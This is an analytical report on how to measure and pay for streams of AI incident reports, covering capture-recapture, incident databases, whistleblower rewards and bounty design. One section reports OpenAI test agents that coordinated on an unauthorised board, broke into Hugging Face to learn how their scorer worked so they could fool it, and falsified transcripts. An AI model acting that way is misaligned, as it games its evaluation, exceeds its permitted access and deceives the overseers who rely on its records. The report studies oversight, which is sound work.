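Coverage is the share of all incidents, known and unknown, that a stream contains. To calculate it, the insurer needs an estimate of the total, which the overlap between streams can provide. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

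Here, the paid feed does the marking. The database contains 12 of the feed's 60 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, its 40 incidents are a fifth of the total:

total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

On this estimate, 112 incidents are missing from both streams. The feed covers 30% of incidents, the database 20%, and the two together 44%. The estimate is rough because the streams share only 12 incidents. A common formula gives a 95% interval of about 120 to 265 for the total number of incidents.

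The method also assumes that the streams are independent, meaning that an incident in one stream is no more likely than any other incident to appear in the other stream. The table shows how the results change with the overlap between the streams.

| Incidents in both streams | Known in total | Feed's exclusive contribution | Feed's Shapley value | Cost per added incident | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
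|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 56 | 58 | $10,714 | 600 | 504 |
| 12 | 88 | 48 | 54 | $12,500 | 200 | 112 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 45 | $20,000 | 80 | 10 |

The last row could describe a feed whose staff read the same news as the database's editors. If there were 200 incidents, both sources would have missed 130, but the estimate would be only 10. The insurer would think it knew about 88% of incidents when it knew about 35%. Worse, the large overlap would look like reassuring agreement between the two sources.

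Streams that cover different kinds of incidents cause the opposite error. If the feed mostly covers incidents inside companies and the database mostly covers those that users notice, they might share only four incidents, and the resulting estimate of 600 would be much too high. OpenAI's embedded assessors have separate assignments, so a lack of overlap between their findings would be very weak evidence about the total. Poor matching also raises the estimate. One stream might describe an incident as "an agent deleting files" and another might describe it as "data loss at an accounting firm". If the insurer failed to match four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 300.

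A random sample avoids much of the problem. Suppose an auditor picks company records at random and confirms 30 incidents, ten of which were already among the 70 in the last row. The two streams then cover about a third of incidents, so the estimated total is 210. This works because the auditor's choice of records doesn't depend on news coverage. Statisticians can also model some of the dependence if they have three or more streams, but they still have to make an assumption about the incidents missing from every stream. Neither method can count an incident that left no trace in any records.

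### What buyers of threat intelligence get

The closest measured parallel is in computer security, where companies sell threat intelligence. Much of it consists of indicators, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that attackers have used. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) defined measures for comparing feeds of these indicators, including volume, exclusive contribution, delay and coverage, and applied them to 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files. It found that most feeds had little in common and that larger feeds weren't necessarily better.

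*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the vendors shared only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators on average. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it about a month after the first. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* describes the two vendors' pictures of the threats as completely different.

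Low overlap means that a second feed would consist almost entirely of new material, but it also suggests that both vendors miss a great deal. If two feeds of 1,000 indicators each had 30 in common, capture-recapture would estimate that about 33,000 indicators exist in total. That estimate would be too high if the vendors watch different regions or industries, so overlap alone can't show how much is missing. Some indicators that appear in only one feed may also be mistakes. Two vendors are unlikely to make the same random mistake, so errors tend to raise a feed's exclusive contribution unless somebody confirms each item.

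Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. Poor coverage and small volume seemed to bother them less than the researchers had expected. They cared more about saving their analysts' time, and mostly judged feeds informally instead of using the measures researchers had proposed. This makes sense for a team that can investigate only a few alerts a day. However, the sample leaves out anyone who had decided the feeds weren't worth buying.

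Researchers still use similar measures. In *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues examine the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of data from public sources. Applying these measures to AI incidents would take more work, because a computer can match two identical internet addresses, but a person has to decide whether two accounts describe the same incident. AI incident feeds may also overlap more than threat intelligence feeds do, since a large AI incident attracts far more attention than one malicious address. Still, these studies suggest that an expensive AI incident feed from a well-known vendor could omit most incidents.

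### What news-based databases see

The free alternative to a paid stream of AI incident reports is usually a database compiled from the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports attached to them, with between one and 58 per incident. Counting reports would therefore overstate the number of incidents about fivefold.

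Public responses from the companies involved could supply the technical details that news reports often lack. The database's editors have tagged such responses since 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. A paid observer with access to logs could therefore add a lot about incidents already in the database by explaining what caused them.

News coverage also affects which incidents the databases include. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor for harm to workers. The OECD's monitor listed 600 such incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, but it classed 35% of them as future threats. Ledford warns that the monitor may overrepresent industries such as entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage.

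The AI Incident Database had no direct way to filter for workers, so Ledford searched it by keyword and classified the results by hand, which produced 57 incidents. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant. A buyer who missed an incident that was in the database might wrongly conclude that only a paid feed had reported it.

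Both trackers rely on the news, so comparing them would give too low an estimate of the total, as in the last row of the earlier table. They also miss what companies don't disclose. For example, OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorised message board in May 2026, but its staff first described this publicly in August.

When several outlets repeat the same information, it can also look like independent evidence. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The AI Incident Database published an informal blog post claiming that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) had become a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran an article based on the post, with a headline that called the post a "study".

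### Borrowing from public health

Abraham and colleagues point out that reported incidents can rise because AI systems have become more harmful per use, because people are using them more, or because people are reporting more of the harm. If reports doubled while use tripled, for instance, reports per use would fall by a third.

They propose treating AI incidents as public-health agencies treat incomplete counts of disease. Analysts would correct the counts for late reporting, divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. A panel of experts would then use the results to place each type of incident in one of six phases:

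1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning that incidents have settled at a high rate
5. Endemic and mitigated, with lower rates and less severe harm
6. Rare and mitigated

The panel is essential because Abraham and colleagues found that statistical models weren't good enough to assign phases by themselves. The phases are much less precise than an incident rate, but governments may be able to act on them when nobody can calculate a reliable rate.

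Self-driving cars made a good test case because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the news-based AI Incident Database with a more complete record. The database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and the database had no incidents for 57% of months.

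Deepfakes had no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers used the number of people who had bookmarked deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a weak substitute because someone who bookmarks a program may never use it, let alone use it to commit fraud.

Paid observers could supply the missing measure of use. If an embedded assessor finds five incidents in a random sample of 20,000 agent sessions, readers can estimate a rate, which they couldn't do from five news stories. An assessor could also notice incidents much sooner than the press, though readers benefit only if the company lets the assessor publish promptly.

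### What outsiders added on the Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a team of outsiders each published a report on the break-in at Hugging Face. The reports were 37 and 91 pages long, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The outsiders' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), revealed no new incident, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI had admitted responsibility on 21 July. But it added several important facts.

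| Question | OpenAI's account | Outsiders' account |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | No overall total | About 1,200 on a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they attack? | To find solutions to a test | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it |
| Did they falsify records? | They tried, but no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified actions, all in small trials |
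| When did agents start using message boards? | May 2026 | Outside the agreed scope |
| Did OpenAI miss warnings? | Yes, including an alert on 27 June | Outside the agreed scope |
| What did they reach at Hugging Face? | 41 production workers, which process datasets, and four private code repositories | Outside the agreed scope |

The difference over motive matters most for preventing another attack. The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to retrieve a secret string, or "flag", from a target program. OpenAI writes that the agents looked for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, though OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Hiding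 the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

The two accounts of falsified records might both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors used logs other than the transcripts the company gave the outsiders. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably trust the transcripts too much. In one trial, the transcript showed an agent running a harmless command, but the output came from a hidden command that had run in its place. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale falsification, but they couldn't rule it out.

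They also described how the agents organised themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. OpenAI's report mentions rules for messages and for settling conflicts, but not this division of labour.

OpenAI's report added more about the company's own failures. After the alert on 27 June, its responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A company can evidently disclose embarrassing facts without an outsider's help, although the public already knew about the break-in by then. Nobody outside OpenAI had to check these parts of the report. Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication, and their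 scope didn't include confirming its claims, one of which is that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Neither report is fully independent of the other. OpenAI chose which dates the outsiders could investigate, supplied their data, and used their analysis in its own report. Where the two reports agree, it may be because they rely on the same records. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, also did much of the outsiders' reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

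Wijk and colleagues used overlap to check whether their data were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched their dataset for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so the check couldn't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Other evidence suggested there was little such communication.

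The investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It added no incidents, so a cost per added incident would be meaningless. It would be fairer to judge the investigation by what readers would otherwise have missed or misunderstood, including the size of the attack, its main motive and the falsified transcripts.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

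Another way to judge a stream is by what people do with it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside evaluations. They identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard.

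Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

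These figures measure visible use, not informativeness. A company might believe a finding and still decide that a fix would cost too much. It might also have known about the problem already, so that the finding was new only to the public. The figures also leave out reassuring results, which can be valuable if they give a company good reason to go ahead with a release.

Many fixes may never become public. A company might keep quiet about a safeguard to avoid helping attackers, or announce it without crediting the evaluator. The study would count either case as no response. If companies publicly document and credit half of their fixes, the 25 documented responses would mean about 50 fixes, or 28% of the significant findings. If they document and credit one in five, there would be about 125 fixes, or 70%.

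Researchers could narrow this range by picking some of the 154 findings at random and asking the evaluators whether the company had fixed the problem. If they asked about 40 and the evaluators confirmed ten fixes, that would suggest about 39 unpublished fixes among the 154, and raise the share of significant findings with a fix from 14% to about 35%. Some evaluators would need the company's permission to answer, and others may never have learned what happened to their findings.

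## How should observers be paid?

Anyone who pays for reports sets a reward for reports that prove right and a penalty, often zero, for reports that prove wrong. Together, the reward and penalty determine how sure an observer has to be before reporting.

### When an observer will report

Suppose an observer earns b if a checker confirms the report and loses c if the checker rejects it. If the chance of confirmation is p, reporting earns p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, while silence earns nothing. An observer who cares only about money therefore reports when

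p > c ÷ (b + c)

With a reward of $900 and a penalty of $100, the threshold is 10%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the observer will report almost anything that takes no effort to send.

The observer bears some costs whether or not the report is right, such as the time it takes to write or retaliation by an employer. If these costs total s, the threshold rises to (c + s) ÷ (b + c). An hour's work worth $50 would raise it from 10% to 15%. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) derives the same rule, expressed as odds, for employees who face retaliation.

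The buyer should want to hear about a case whenever checking it is worthwhile, which means that

best threshold = cost of checking a report ÷ cost of a missed incident

If a check costs $500 and a missed incident costs $5,000, the best threshold is 10%, so the prices above are right. If a missed incident costs $50,000, the threshold should be 1%, and the penalty that goes with a $900 reward is about $9. A team with a backlog should use a higher cost per check, because each check delays another.

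Who sets the prices also matters, because a company that ignores the harm to its users will choose a higher threshold and hear about fewer incidents.

### Who a penalty keeps away

The threshold applies to the chance of confirmation, which can be much lower than the chance that the report is true. An engineer may be certain that an agent switched off a monitor but have only a 5% chance of proving it, because the logs are gone. At a threshold of 10%, the engineer stays silent. If the checker works for the observed company and confirms only half of real faults, observers with the same threshold will wait until they are 20% sure of a fault before reporting it.

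Penalties also affect poor observers more than rich ones. If losing a dollar hurts a student three times as much as gaining one helps, a $100 penalty works like a $300 penalty and raises the student's threshold for reporting to 25%. A security firm with the same evidence would still report at 10%.

Insiders also risk their careers. With a reward of $900,000, a penalty of $100,000 and an expected career loss of $300,000, an insider's threshold for reporting is 40%. Lowering it to 10% would take a reward of $3.9 million, but that reward would also lower the threshold to 2.5% for people with no career to lose, and some of them might make things up.

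### False accusations

Buccirossi and colleagues model this danger with an employee who knows whether the employer has broken the law and decides whether to accuse it. The court sometimes reaches the wrong verdict. An employee who makes an accusation collects a reward if the employer is convicted and pays a penalty if not.

Suppose the court upholds 70% of true accusations and 20% of false ones, and employers don't retaliate. Employees will then make true accusations and no false ones if the threshold is between 20% and 70%. If it is higher, nobody reports, and if it is lower, employees accuse innocent employers too. The reward of $900,000 and penalty of $100,000 would fail because an employee would earn $100,000 on average from a false accusation.

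False accusations also weaken the incentive to obey the law. With a fine of $10 million, breaking the law raises an employer's expected fine by $7 million if employees report only real wrongdoing. If employees accuse everyone, an innocent employer already expects to pay $2 million, so breaking the law raises the expected fine by only $5 million.

A more accurate court would help on both counts. If it upheld 95% of true accusations and 2% of false ones, almost any threshold would work. Demanding stronger proof is riskier, because it also makes true accusations harder to win. *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2021), the published version of the model, concludes that reward schemes aren't viable where courts are imprecise, protection is weak or penalties for false reports are mild. Courts could be imprecise about AI incidents, since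 the company often holds the only records. Large rewards are therefore safest for incidents that leave logs an investigator can demand.

In the basic model, employees are punished whenever their accusations fail, even if they told the truth. Penalising only deliberate fabrication would deter fewer honest people. American programmes come closer to this by taking tips under penalty of perjury. In a VoxEU column, Buccirossi and colleagues write that false reports haven't been a major problem in the United States. They also cite a study of fraud at large American companies, in which employees exposed 41% of cases in industries where rewards were available and 14% elsewhere. Those industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may explain only part of the gap.

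### Experiments on rewards and protection

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by varying the reward at random. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), 471 participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could increase the firm's income by breaking the law, which cost each of six members of the public two units of money (a unit was worth 50 cents). An employee who reported the manager lost five units, and the manager lost 14. In some sessions the employee also received a reward of ten units, for a net gain of five.

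In an experiment described in a 2017 draft by Butler and colleagues, offering employees a reward for reporting a manager who broke the law significantly increased reporting, without substantially weakening the effect of public approval or disapproval. But employees could report only managers who had broken the law, so the experiment couldn't show whether rewards attract false accusations.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for staying silent and even simple commands all made participants more likely to report. An AI company or regulator could use commands at almost no cost by telling people plainly that they must report.

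Rewards can also discourage reporting. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, by Fiorin, describes a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education reported confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Among employees who saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, an offer of money reduced reporting. Fiorin attributes this to a dislike of being paid to harm others. Engineers might feel the same about a report that could get a colleague dismissed, but probably less so about one that only leads to a change in a model.

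Protecting people from retaliation has had mixed results. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran an experiment in which an employer could misbehave, an employee could report it and a prosecutor chose whether to investigate. Employees reported more misbehaviour when a report protected them from dismissal. But the expected improvements in detection and deterrence didn't occur, and prosecutors responded less to reports.

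*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Roider, Muehlheusser and Mechtenberg), an earlier version of the paper, found that easily obtained protection increased both true and fraudulent reports. The later paper is more cautious, because false claims couldn't fully explain why prosecutors became less responsive. It notes that the US agency that handles whistleblower complaints dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. A dismissed complaint isn't necessarily false, but officials who dismiss more than half of the complaints they decide may come to expect little from new ones.

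### Searches that find nothing

A bounty pays nothing for a careful search that finds no fault, although that result may be what the buyer needs to know. Suppose a search costs $2,000 in time, 10% of deployments are faulty and the observer detects 80% of faults. The search succeeds 8% of the time, so the prize has to be at least $25,000 for the observer to break even. If only 1% of deployments were faulty, the prize would have to be at least $250,000. With a fixed prize, observers would therefore search less as systems became safer, and nobody could tell whether reports had fallen because there were fewer faults or fewer searches.

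A fixed fee pays for the search, but an assessor can take the fee without searching. With the same figures, and ignoring false alarms, a careful assessor reports no fault in 92% of cases and one who doesn't search reports no fault in 100%, so a single report of no fault is very weak evidence that the assessor searched.

Backchecks are weaker here than in Gujarat, where a second measurement could contradict any invented reading. An equally skilled inspector who rechecks 20% of deployments will expose a missed fault in 1.6% of an idle assessor's jobs and 0.3% of a careful one's. The assessor would have to lose about $156,000 for each exposed miss to make idleness unprofitable.

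Seeded cases reveal idleness much faster. If every job includes one, an idle assessor always misses it and a careful one misses it 20% of the time, so a $2,500 penalty for each miss is enough to deter idleness. The buyer would also have to raise the fee by about $500 to cover the careful assessor's expected penalties. This works only if assessors can't recognise the seeded case.

### When only some of the work counts

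Paying for results can also draw attention away from work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing because the tests don't measure them. One teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

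A bounty hunter has a similar choice. Suppose a minor flaw takes two hours to find, while tracing a serious incident takes 50 hours and succeeds half the time. At $500 per confirmed finding, the hunter earns $250 an hour from minor flaws and an average of $5 an hour from serious incidents. The prize for a serious incident would have to be $25,000 to match the hourly earnings from minor flaws. Many bounties pay more for severe findings, but this gives hunters a reason to exaggerate severity, so the organiser has to check their severity claims.

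Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it for a worker's attention become harder to measure. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even if some results are easy to count. A fixed wage suits embedded assessors because their most useful work may be explaining why an agent misbehaved or ruling out a false alarm. A bonus for each incident they report would encourage them to rush both tasks.

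One remedy is to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. For AI, hunters could earn bounties for flaws that anyone can reproduce, while assessors on fixed pay read logs and investigate causes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict outside work most tightly when the main job is hard to measure, because outside work divides attention. Conflicts of interest already justify limiting an embedded assessor's other business with the company, and this finding adds to the case.

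### Six ways to pay

Each of the designs below deals with one of these problems and causes another.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Problem it creates | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee with random backchecks | Careful searches that find nothing go unpaid | Idle work is hard to catch when incidents are rare, and the second inspector needs access too | Pollution audits in Gujarat. AI companies pay fixed fees, but without published random backchecks |
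| Bounty for new, verified findings only | Duplicate and invented reports | Unsuccessful searches go unpaid, and the organiser can claim it already knew | Common for software and AI flaws |
| Refundable deposit | Floods of cheap reports | Deters poor observers and those who can't prove a true report | No AI programme described here |
| Central fund with random assignment | Companies pick lenient assessors | Assessors may lack the right skills, and the fund can't force a company to give access | Pollution audits in Gujarat. Proposed for AI without random assignment |
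| Levy on developers | Companies can refuse to contribute | Needs a law, and companies may lobby over how the money is spent | Not in AI. The published plan relies on voluntary contributions |
| State reward office | Insiders lose too much by speaking | Many weak tips, and no reward unless the conduct breaks a law | US securities regulation. Proposed for AI |

How well a deposit works depends on which reports qualify for a refund. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl, five were confirmed as vulnerabilities and another 36 were ordinary bugs. With a $500 prize for each vulnerability and a $100 deposit on each report, the sender would lose $1,500 if curl refunded deposits only for vulnerabilities, but gain $2,100 if it refunded them for ordinary bugs too. Refunding both would discourage nonsense without punishing people for misjudging how serious a real bug is.

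If a bounty pays only for new findings, the organiser could file a dated list of known faults with an outsider before the programme opens. Hunters could then trust the organiser when it rejects a report because the fault was already known. Such a bounty also pays nothing to the second person who finds a fault, even though a second report can help confirm the first.

### Proposals for AI

The most detailed funding plan, published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025, would create a common AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The plan also calls for accreditation, regular rotation of assessors, and a protected channel for reporting interference.

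Under the plan, a company could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. But the plan doesn't propose random assignment, so assessors would still have a reason to please whoever chooses them for the fund. Random assignment would have to account for expertise, because a specialist in biological weapons can't easily replace someone who studies models' internal workings.

Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The Frontier Model Forum already has a pooled AI Safety Fund, which the plan suggests expanding. In the 2026 arrangements, however, Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their own assessors.

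Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would pay insiders 10–30% of the resulting fine, or more, because AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers. The reward would stay below the fine so that an employee and employer couldn't profit by arranging a violation, collecting the reward, paying the fine and sharing the difference. The office would also accept anonymous tips and advise people who aren't sure they have enough evidence.

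Beri and Baker suggest that auditors perhaps shouldn't be equally eligible, because they already have reasons to report wrongdoing. Embedded assessors also call for caution, because if they could earn a share of a fine, companies would be less willing to let them in and readers would have to worry about exaggerated findings.

The office would also have to decide whether employees must complain inside the company first. Buccirossi and colleagues argue against requiring this, because managers involved in wrongdoing could use the warning to buy an employee's silence. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. Between 40% and 83% had doubted that anyone would act on their tip. In the reporting formula, such doubt lowers the chance of confirmation, so visibly acting on earlier tips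 could bring in new ones without a larger reward.

No AI whistleblower office of this kind exists yet, and paying observers a share of fines would require AI laws with large enough fines. American financial regulators already run such offices, so it can be done, but they enforce much older and clearer rules.

Rethink Priorities proposed three kinds of bounty for outsiders in 2023. In the first, which it preferred, an independent organisation or government would define dangerous behaviour and pay up to $1 million to anyone who elicited it from a publicly available model. In the second, a company's expert panel would award up to $10,000. In the third, trusted hunters would test private systems for up to $100,000. Anthropic's invitation-only bounties resemble the third design. Palisade's contest was independent but much smaller than the first.

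Rethink Priorities also suggests that hunters could propose an issue to investigate and get the organiser to commit to a prize for certain findings. This would reduce arguments about whether a finding counts, though hunters would still not be paid for unsuccessful searches. Rethink Priorities warns that if a company requires secrecy, a bounty may pay people to keep quiet about problems they would otherwise have published.

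### A prize for AI models

In May 2025, the organisers of a small experiment tried to pay directly for information from AI models. They offered several models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what people intended. They promised to divide the money according to how important and convincing each report was compared with the others, and ran each model five times.

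Answers claiming misalignment came from only two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (once) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all five times). These answers mostly described familiar flaws, such as biased text and invented facts. The organisers judged them valid but fairly minor and split the prize equally among the six. They then spent the money as requested in the answers, on a donation to alignment research and a test of Flash for bias.

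The experiment provides very little evidence about whether such payments work. The organisers had no independent record of each model's faults, so they couldn't measure what the models left out. They also saw similar answers in trial runs where they told the models there would be no real reward. A false claim carried no penalty, so an observer motivated by money would have claimed misalignment every time, but the models denied it in most of their answers.
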